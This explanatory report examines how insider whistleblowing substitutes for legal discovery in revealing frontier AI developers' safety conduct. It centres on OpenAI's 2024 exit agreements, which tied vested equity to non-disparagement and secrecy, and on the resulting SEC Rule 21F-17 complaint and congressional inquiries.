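# Insider whistleblowing as a substitute for legal discovery in exposing AI developers' safety conduct

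## What legal discovery reveals and why AI safety conduct often escapes it

Whistleblowing by current and former insiders has become one of the main ways the public learns how frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, handle safety. This includes what their tests found, how they decided to release a product, and whether they kept their promises about security and research. In older industries, much of this kind of information came out through lawsuits. American courts allow discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce documents, including internal company records, and answer questions under oath.

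Discovery usually starts only after someone has suffered harm and sued. The gravest risks of advanced AI, such as help with a mass-casualty weapon or a system that escapes its operators' control, rarely give anyone grounds to sue before the harm occurs. Employees who speak up, resign or leak documents have therefore exposed some of the conduct that discovery would otherwise reveal.

### How discovery works

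Cases in federal court follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect in 1938 and last changed in 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* page. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and why the law provides a remedy. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint would fail even if its factual claims were true. For decades, a plaintiff could survive this motion by giving little more than fair notice of the claim. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court began requiring enough facts to make a claim "plausible." A law firm's client alert, *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (Sher, Logue and Arzón, 2009), reported that a plaintiff with nothing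 but conclusions cannot "unlock the doors of discovery." A Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), warned that judges could now dismiss a complaint whenever they thought it more likely than not that nothing illegal had happened.

The plaintiff therefore needs internal documents to make the claim plausible, but can't get them through discovery until the claim is already plausible. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) recalls that commentators predicted at the time that good cases would be dismissed for this reason, although the article's title suggests that the older, easier standard has been gradually returning. Someone who wants to sue over an AI developer's internal testing would find it hard to overcome this problem without an insider's help.

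The lawyers must ordinarily meet to plan the exchange of information before either side can demand anything. Under the rules reprinted in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), each side must identify the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case within 14 days of that meeting. This requirement doesn't cover damaging documents, so the other side has to ask for them.

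In discovery, a party can use document requests to seek any material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The proportionality test weighs the importance of the issues and each side's access to the information against the burden of producing it. Requests can cover emails, databases and recordings. They can also describe a whole category, so a plaintiff can ask for every safety test on a given model without knowing whether any particular test took place. The company has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must state whether it is holding anything back because of the objection.

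Depositions come next in most cases, though the rules allow any order. A deposition is an interview under oath, outside the courtroom, with a word-for-word record. Each side can take ten depositions without special permission, each limited to seven hours in one day. A party can also name the company itself as the witness. The company must then choose people to testify on its behalf about everything "known or reasonably available to the organization," which makes it harder to send an executive who knows nothing.

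Parties can withhold some material from discovery. Privilege protects certain confidential communications, mainly those between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A company that withholds a document on these grounds must say so and describe the document well enough for its opponent to contest the claim. If a safety review was part of a request for legal advice, a plaintiff may learn that the review exists but not what it concluded.

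Other material reaches the plaintiff's lawyers but not the public. A judge can, for good cause, issue a protective order that seals a deposition or restricts who may see trade secrets and confidential research. Much of an AI developer's safety record, including test results, training details, and known weaknesses, could plausibly fall into those categories.

Courts enforce all these demands with sanctions. If a company refuses to answer or answers evasively, its opponent can ask the judge to order it to comply. If the company disobeys the order, the judge may treat disputed facts as established, enter judgment against the company or hold it in contempt. A separate part of Rule 37 covers lost electronic records. If a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the harshest penalties,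 such as telling the jury to presume that the missing records were unfavorable, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

That rule covers only records that a party should have kept "in the anticipation or conduct of litigation." A developer that has a near miss with a model, and has no reason to expect a lawsuit over it, can therefore delete the chat messages about it without breaching this particular rule.

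### Why a future catastrophe seldom has a plaintiff

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* divides the test for standing into three parts. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, particular to that person, and either actual or imminent. It must also be likely that the defendant caused the injury and that a court can remedy it.

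The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how strict the injury requirement can be. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Because the service checked only first and last names, it flagged thousands of innocent people. A class of 8,185 of them sued, and a jury awarded more than $60 million. The Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of them could seek damages for the company's careless procedures, because TransUnion had not sent the others' misleading reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but the Court likened it to an insulting letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

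Those 6,332 people also argued that they had faced a risk of future harm. The Court answered with the example of a woman driving home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue for damages if he crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely, however real the danger was. A developer that releases a model without the tests its own policy calls for, and by luck causes no harm, is in much the same position as that driver.

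Congress cannot remove the requirement of concrete harm by letting everyone sue. The Supreme Court held that people without a concrete harm may not go to federal court simply to enforce general compliance with the law, which it said is the executive branch's job. Government agencies can issue subpoenas and other demands that recipients are legally required to obey, but only within the powers that a statute gives them, and they need some reason to investigate.

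*TransUnion* left some ways to sue over a risk. A person at risk can still ask for an injunction, an order to stop the dangerous conduct, if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial." In a case about an AI catastrophe, the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the danger is near and likely, even though experts disagree about this and much of the best evidence would be in the developer's files. The Court also did not decide whether the distress of knowing about a risk could itself count as an injury. BCLP's *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, another law firm's note, pointed to state courts, some of which have looser standing rules. State courts would help only a plaintiff who can name a law that the company broke and that private people may enforce.

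Rule 27 of Title V does let a person ask a court, before any lawsuit exists, for permission to question a witness in order to preserve testimony. The petitioner must expect to be a party to a future case that cannot yet begin, and must name the witnesses and describe the substance of what each is expected to say. This makes the rule a poor tool for investigation, because someone who doesn't yet know what happened inside a company can hardly provide those details.

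Ordinary harms from software can lack a plaintiff too, because the people affected may not know about them. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. The lawyer explained that the people who lost out were hard to identify, since users cannot know what they are not seeing. Katyal adds that companies' ownership of their algorithms makes them resistant to discovery, and she proposes whistleblower protection to counter trade secrecy.

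Some lawsuits now give plaintiffs access to AI developers' files. Families have sued over deaths and injuries that they blame on chatbots, and Elon Musk has sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, over its departure from its nonprofit origins. These plaintiffs can plead an injury that has already occurred. But discovery covers only material relevant to the claims and defenses in the case. A family suing over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager has little basis for requesting the company's tests of whether its models can help with biological weapons.

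Discovery can come very late even when many people have been injured. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, uses tobacco as its example. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Internal documents show that the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while they publicly stressed uncertainty. The large settlement with state and territory attorneys general came only in 1998, after litigation had brought out the documents and exposed the deception, decades into a public health crisis. The report cautions that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but its point about timing doesn't depend on motives.

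### What only insiders know

Developers publish a fair amount about their models, but they choose most of it themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the developers do to reduce them. Five kinds of fact about safety conduct are especially hard to establish from outside:

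- Evaluation results that the company has not published. Outsiders see the reported score and miss the alarming trial run or the test that the company skipped. Where an external group did the testing, readers also need to know how much time and access it had, who paid it and what it was free to disclose.
- Release decisions. A published safety policy describes how a company intends to decide. Staff know who objected, what the deadline was and whether management followed the policy.
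- Security lapses. The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model. Bommasani and colleagues note that it is unclear whether leading developers use several recommended protections, including access controls and detection of insider threats.
- Resources for safety teams. A company can announce that it will give its safety researchers a certain amount of staff or computing power. The researchers know whether they got it.
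- Internal use of unreleased models. A developer can put a new model to work on its own research long before it sells access. During that time there are no customers to notice a problem, let alone to sue.

Discovery could reach all of these facts in a suitable lawsuit. Otherwise, the practical sources are the company itself, a regulator with the power to demand information, and the people who work there.

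### The three outlets and the gap in the law

An insider can raise a concern within the company, with a manager, a compliance office or the board. They can also take it to an authority, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislator, or to the public, usually through a journalist, an open letter or a leaked document.

An internal report can fix a problem quickly and protects secrets, but it leaves the matter with the people who may have caused it. An authority with jurisdiction can use a report as grounds for a formal demand. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about infringements. Going public brings the most pressure and usually the most legal risk for the insider. It can also lead to legal demands for evidence. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told the press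 in 2018 how it had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. As Katyal recounts, he risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements, and his account triggered a series of federal inquiries.

The law protects only some whistleblower reports, depending on their content, their recipient and what the employee believed. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for a report that qualifies as a protected disclosure. This protection is especially important in the United States because most private employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid.

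Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, find that many of these laws center on violations of the law. Much risky conduct at an AI developer may be legal. Their example is a company that releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy, which is clearly risky but may break no law. An engineer who reports a forged test certificate to a regulator is probably protected by a statute, but one who reports that the company cut its testing from months to days may not be. The second engineer is more likely to be protected if the company misled investors or customers about its testing, since the report then concerns possible fraud.

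The same report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports about risk, and it raises the question of whether to protect contractors as well as employees. It also notes that existing protections are generally weaker in the private sector, which produces most of the leading models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has since narrowed the gap for some employees.

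### Five questions for comparing the two routes

Insider accounts and court-ordered documents are both evidence about what a company did, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. Can anyone compel the disclosure? A litigant with a live case can. An insider decides alone whether to come forward, and what to bring.
2. Is it complete? In discovery, a lawyer or the party must sign each initial disclosure as complete and correct, after reasonable inquiry, and the company must correct it if it later proves wrong. Privilege still leaves holes. An insider knows only part of the company and may pass on only part of that.
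3. Is it authentic? A party can formally ask its opponent to admit that a document is genuine, and if the opponent does not respond within 30 days, the court treats it as genuine for that case. A journalist who receives a leaked memo has to verify it by other means.
4. Can it be cross-examined? The other side's lawyers can question a witness at a deposition much as they would at trial. Nobody has that opportunity with an anonymous source or the signatory of an open letter, unless the person later testifies.
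5. Does it come before the harm? Discovery in a suit for damages almost never does. An employee can raise the alarm while the model is still in testing.

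## How OpenAI's exit agreements kept former employees silent

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract promising never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The contract also required them to keep its terms secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was staying quiet by choice.

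The terms became public when the news site Vox obtained and published OpenAI documents, including the agreement governing the holding company for employees' equity and the letter and release that people received when they resigned.

### How OpenAI could cancel equity that employees had earned

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are shares in its profits held through a company, Aestas. Many employees expected units to make up most of their earnings. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of each grant vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees tended to assume that vested units were theirs to keep, like wages already paid.

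Under the agreement, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims," a promise not to sue over anything that happened before they left. Otherwise, OpenAI would treat all their units, including the vested ones, as "cancelled and reduced to zero," and they would have to return any payouts on the units they had received since leaving.

A general release normally just ends legal claims, so an employee who read this clause had little reason to worry. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company," which let OpenAI decide what else to put in it when someone resigned. The agreement prevented OpenAI from using the release to take away a few rights, such as the right to sue over anything the company did after the employee left, but it didn't protect the right to criticize the company.

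### What departing employees had to sign

In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a resigning employee to sign the release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units." But the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days.

Contracts usually need consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. In this agreement, OpenAI offered only to let the employee "retain all equity Units" that had vested, which the employee had already earned. It is unclear whether a court would have enforced the agreement. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

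In return, the employee gave up all legal claims against OpenAI that the law allows people to waive, expressly including claims about whistleblowing and retaliation. They also accepted several limits on what they could say:

- **Non-disparagement.** The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements or public facts. A dry technical criticism might have been safe, but the employee would have been betting their equity on someone else's reading of "reasonably calculated."
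- **Secrecy about the agreement.** The employee had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever." They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but if any of these people talked, the employee was liable.
- **Secrecy about the company.** The employee could not reveal "proprietary information," which included OpenAI's policies, operational procedures, staffing and practices. That covers much of what only insiders know about safety conduct. The employee also had to return all company documents, so anyone who obeyed the contract left with only their memory.

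If OpenAI proved that a former employee who had signed the agreement later breached it, the company could take back their equity units and recover its legal fees. Disputes would have gone mainly to private arbitration instead of court, keeping even a fight over the contract largely out of public view.

The release allowed some disclosures. Employees could give information to a government agency, though they waived any money they might receive for taking part in its investigation. They could also obey a valid court order if they promptly notified the company's HR department. A litigant or regulator with compulsory process could therefore still obtain their evidence. The contract mainly discouraged them from volunteering it to the public. A later complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) challenged the terms on agencies under Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding reports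 of possible securities violations.

### Control over who could sell

OpenAI is a private company, so its employees can't sell their equity on a stock exchange. They mostly have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale the company arranges with outside investors. Under the Aestas agreement, OpenAI decided who could take part. It could also buy out a former employee at any time, at what the agreement calls fair market value, in its "sole and absolute discretion."

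Another clause let OpenAI cancel the vested units of people it removed from the holding company on certain grounds. One of those grounds was broad, requiring only the company's own good-faith judgment that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described the clause as covering any employee whom OpenAI fired, which is broader than the text.

OpenAI used its control over sales as a threat. When one former employee declined to sign the first release and sought legal advice, the company sent him new papers. In these, it dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events." A former employee barred from these sales might own millions of dollars in equity and be unable to sell any of it for years. OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never cancelled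 anyone's vested units.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022. He resigned in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans). He did not sign the release.

On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should reward Kokotajlo for his refusal. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he gave up was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. The Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wanted to remain able to criticize the company, although he didn't yet know what criticisms he would want to make. The confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

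In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned, and people wondered why former staff said so little. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on May 17 by the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), offered an explanation. It reported that OpenAI's exit agreements included a lifelong ban on criticism and a secrecy clause, and that employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

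Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized publicly the next day. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Piper's second report for Vox, published on May 22, added the documents and quoted emails from OpenAI representatives to departing staff. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days." When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing could affect their equity and said that "we're just doing things by the book." In a leaked message to employees, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about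 a month earlier.

### What the signatures prove

Kwon signed the exit letter as general counsel, alongside Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Altman's signature appears three times on the Aestas agreement, dated April 10, 2023.

This is strong evidence that the threat was company policy rather than something the HR department improvised. It also makes Kwon's account hard to accept, because his letter is short and plainly states the condition on vested units. He might have approved a template years earlier and stopped reading it, but he was the company's top lawyer at the time.

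The case against Altman is weaker. His signature shows that he approved an agreement that let OpenAI cancel vested units, but not that he read that clause, which is on about the fiftieth page, or knew staff were using it to make departing employees sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Chief executives sign many long contracts that their lawyers prepare. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggest Altman did know, which is more than a signature can show. Piper wrote that they "complicate" his claim, which seems about right. OpenAI did not answer her question about whether the signatures contradicted his statement.

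In a lawsuit, a plaintiff's lawyers could have requested non-privileged drafts of the agreement and emails about the exit process, and asked Altman under oath who proposed the clause. The leak produced authentic documents quickly, but nobody could compel the people who signed them to explain what they knew.

OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested equity may well be true. Piper reported no case in which it had, and according to Wikipedia, Kokotajlo kept his units. But the threat could still work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity," The Decoder reported.

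### The choice an employee faced

Kokotajlo's figures show why most people signed. If his $2 million in units was 85% of his family's wealth, losing them would have left the family with about $350,000. He could keep the units by signing the release but risked losing all of them if he refused, and he had no way of knowing that OpenAI would later promise not to take them.

If an employee in Kokotajlo's position had thought there was only a 10% chance of losing the units, the average loss from refusing to sign would have been $200,000. That figure understates the harm to someone with most of their wealth in one company. Economists often assume that people care about the percentage by which their wealth changes, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. On that assumption, a 10% chance of losing 85% of one's wealth is as bad as a certain loss of about 17%, or roughly $400,000.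 Kokotajlo wrote as though the loss were certain, which would make the cost of refusing the full $2 million.

The benefit of refusing to sign was much harder to estimate. An employee who had nothing critical to say on their last day would be paying to keep the option of speaking out, which they might never use. If they did use it, the public would get most of the benefit, while the employee would bear the whole loss. Even someone who cared deeply about safety could reasonably decide to sign.

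### Why nobody knew how many people had signed

The secrecy clause hid all these decisions. Former employees who had signed could not say so, and most current employees did not know they would face the clause when they left. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that the contracts silenced hundreds of former employees, but no public list existed to check this against.

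The title refers to a trick that some internet companies used when the law forbade them to reveal government demands for client data. They posted a notice that they had never received such a demand, and took it down if one arrived. Former OpenAI staff could do something similar, because anyone who had never signed an exit agreement was free to say so. Silence remains ambiguous, though, because a former employee who says nothing may have signed or may just not want to discuss an old job.

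The secrecy also made it harder to tell which former employees had been released from their non-disparagement clauses. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes one who received an email from OpenAI lifting the clause, then noticed that the ban on mentioning the agreement still seemed to apply. This person asked HR for permission to disclose the agreement, and the company gave it. Others may have kept quiet because they too thought the ban still applied.

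The lack of public criticism from former staff before May 2024 was therefore very weak evidence that they had no complaints about OpenAI's safety conduct.

### What OpenAI changed

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI announced the reversal in an internal memo, according to Quartz. The company also told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual."

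A mutual provision is one in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people had one. Senior staff are probably more likely to have negotiated such terms and would also know the most about major safety decisions, so the exception could matter even if it covers few people. The reversal also left confidentiality duties in place. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but could still face a claim for revealing the internal test results that led them to think so. Kokotajlo later helped organize the 2024 "right to warn" letter, which asked AI companies for broader freedom to raise concerns.

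OpenAI took longer to loosen its control over equity sales. CNBC (2024) reported in June that new rules would give current and former staff the same sales limit. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million, compared with $10 million for current ones. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the clause that let it buy people out against their will, and it stopped excluding former employees who worked for competitors from sales. That last change seems to conflict with a spokesperson's statement to Vox in May that former employees had always been eligible to sell "regardless of where they work."

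Fortune (2024) reported in December that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank in the next big sale. But current staff still come first when employees want to sell more than investors want to buy, and OpenAI still controls every sale. In a July 2025 notice, OpenAI (2025) warned that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. He did not describe any threat from OpenAI, but former employees have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that decides when they can sell.

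### Exit terms at Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic, a rival developer founded by several former OpenAI employees, also used non-disparagement clauses. After a LessWrong user raised the issue in mid-2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote there that the company had included the clauses by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since June 1.

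Severance is normally an extra payment, so a person who refuses to sign still keeps what they have already earned. That puts much less pressure on them than OpenAI's terms did. The two companies were more alike in their secrecy. McCandlish first wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Former employees disputed this, and the later Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* cites their accounts that the gag clauses were explicit. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. Anthropic also promised not to enforce the old clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Like OpenAI, it made an exception for mutual agreements, which it said it would continue to honor.

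Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose equity he already owned, Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned, as ordinarily happens when someone leaves a job early.

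The public knows much less about exit terms at other developers, and a secrecy clause like OpenAI's would make those terms just as hard to discover. Axios noted that researchers who resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so they could sell any vested shares without waiting for their former employer to arrange a sale.

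## The SEC complaint over OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 left open whether its exit agreements had broken the law. That summer, one or more anonymous whistleblowers from the company filed a complaint with the SEC, the federal agency that regulates the sale of stocks and other investments. They argued that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged employees from reporting to the government, and asked the agency to investigate and fine the company.

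### How a securities rule can reach a private company

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a program that pays people for reporting securities violations to the SEC and protects them from retaliation. A company could undermine the program by making its employees promise to keep quiet, so the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17(a) the following year. "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation, according to *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule, unless the agreement covers certain information about a lawyer's work for a client. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, a second part of the rule lets its staff talk to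 that person without the consent of the company's lawyers.

The rule applies to any "person," so it covers private companies, which also sell securities, as well as companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI has raised billions of dollars from investors and arranges sales of its employees' equity. Lying to the buyers in either kind of deal could be securities fraud, and an employee who knew about the lie could report it to the SEC.

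The SEC (2023) applied the rule to a private company when it charged Monolith Resources, an energy and technology business in Nebraska. Monolith had made some departing employees give up any award they might earn by helping a government investigation. It paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. In setting that sum, the SEC took into account Monolith's efforts to fix the problem, which included telling former employees that they could still collect awards.

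There is some dispute over the SEC's authority to write such a broad rule. National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17* found one decision, from a federal court in New York, that rejected the challenge. Other courts don't have to follow it, so OpenAI could have raised the same argument if the SEC had sued.

### What the whistleblowers alleged

The complaint itself remains confidential. The public knows its main claims from a letter that the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, on July 1, 2024. A press release from his law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

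- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC. An employee who took such a clause literally could think that telling the agency about a fraud would breach the contract.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. Anyone who asked for consent would have revealed that they were about to make a report.
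- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained violations. Someone who obeyed could not show the SEC the evidence.
- Employees had to give up money that Congress intended as an incentive for whistleblowers. They could still make a report, but they had less reason to take the risk.

Kohn attached agreements to the complaint as exhibits, but only some of OpenAI's contracts are public, so outsiders can't check every claim. The fourth claim has the best support, because in the release that Vox published, departing employees waived any money for taking part in an agency's investigation. The first claim fits that release less well, since it allowed employees to give information to government agencies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) said the letter alleged that OpenAI prohibited employees from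 communicating with the SEC about violations, which goes further than the published release. The whistleblowers may have had other contracts in mind, as Kohn also complained about agreements that people had to sign to get a job at OpenAI.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA and to fine the company for all the improper ones. He also wanted OpenAI to tell current and former employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC, and to correct its "culture of secrecy." The inspection might have been the most useful of these remedies for outsiders, because a regulator with all the contracts could have counted how many people had signed exit agreements.

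Kohn argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI was already fixing its contracts, to send a message to the rest of the industry. He also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to enforce existing laws against harms from the technology. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### From an anonymous filing to a Senate inquiry

Whistleblowers also gave the letter to the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who had criticized restrictive NDAs for more than a decade. The Washington Post obtained a copy from a source in Congress and broke the story on July 13. Grassley's office then shared the letter with the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

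Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's staff on July 19 and July 29 and asked for records. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and gave him two weeks to answer three questions. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and requested copies of any new versions. He asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He also asked for the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation of the company during that period.

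The question about permission was especially useful because the records could have shown whether OpenAI had ever stopped a particular report. But as the senior minority-party member of the Senate Budget Committee, Grassley could not issue a subpoena on his own, so OpenAI could decide how much to tell him. He later introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

### OpenAI's answer

A different group of lawmakers, five senators including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked in a *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to remove other terms that could penalize critics, such as its power to block equity sales. Kwon replied by repeating the company's promise from May, with the same exception for mutual agreements, according to a syndicated report on NDTV.

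OpenAI addressed reports to the government more directly in its internal *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October. Under the policy, the company does not prohibit anyone from reporting to agencies or giving them documents. In a version from January 2026, OpenAI (2026) told staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not need to notify the company first. If OpenAI follows this policy, it no longer requires the consent that the whistleblowers complained about. But the policy's section on outside reports doesn't mention awards, so a former employee who signed the old waiver can't tell from it whether they could still collect one.

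Another problem is that the policy's ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees cannot enforce in court, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers.

### What the SEC has done, and what it could have done

More than two years later, the SEC has taken no public action on the complaint. It normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have opened and closed one without announcing it, or it may never have opened one.

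Earlier cases suggest what a successful complaint might have achieved. In 2015, the engineering contractor KBR became the first company to pay a penalty under the rule. Its confidentiality statement had required employees to get permission from its top lawyer before discussing certain matters with outsiders. KBR paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, and agreed to contact employees who had signed the statement. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 over secrecy terms in agreements with its clients.

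The case most like OpenAI's is the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), from May of that year. About 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer signed agreements in order to receive severance. Like OpenAI's release, the agreements let them take part in an SEC investigation but required them to give up any award. The SEC knew of no one who had stayed silent because of the clause and of no attempt to enforce it, and Foot Locker had begun removing it before the agency got in touch. The SEC still found a violation, and the company paid $148,000.

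OpenAI's most obvious defenses would be that it never enforced its terms and has since dropped them, but neither point protected Foot Locker from a penalty. However, Foot Locker settled without admitting the SEC's findings, so no judge has ruled on the agency's reasoning in that case.

Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates Foot Locker's penalty at $1,000 per agreement. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, so at the same rate OpenAI would owe about $500,000. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports that the company is seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the fine trivial. A published order with the number of signatures and the wording of the clauses would probably have been more useful to the public than the fine.

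Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) took the Foot Locker case as a sign that the SEC would keep prioritizing whistleblower protections under its current chair, Paul Atkins. But Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) noted that the penalty was significantly lower than many earlier ones, and according to Debevoise, the case was the first such settlement since January 2025. With only one small case in 16 months, the SEC seems to have slowed its enforcement of these protections rather than kept prioritizing them.

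### How much an award could be worth

The SEC pays an award when a whistleblower's original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected, and the SEC chooses the percentage.

For an award to cover the roughly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked, the SEC would have to collect about $6.7 million if it paid the maximum of 30 percent, or about $20 million if it paid the minimum of 10 percent.

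A complaint about contracts alone will seldom earn that much. The penalties against KBR, Monolith and Foot Locker were all far below $1 million, too small to qualify for an award on their own. The program offers more to someone who can prove that a developer defrauded its investors, since the sanctions for fraud can be much larger. Even then, an award is uncertain. *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reported that the SEC made no awards from October through December 2025, the first three months of its 2026 fiscal year. Atkins has argued that the program creates "perverse incentives."

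### Giving trade secrets to officials

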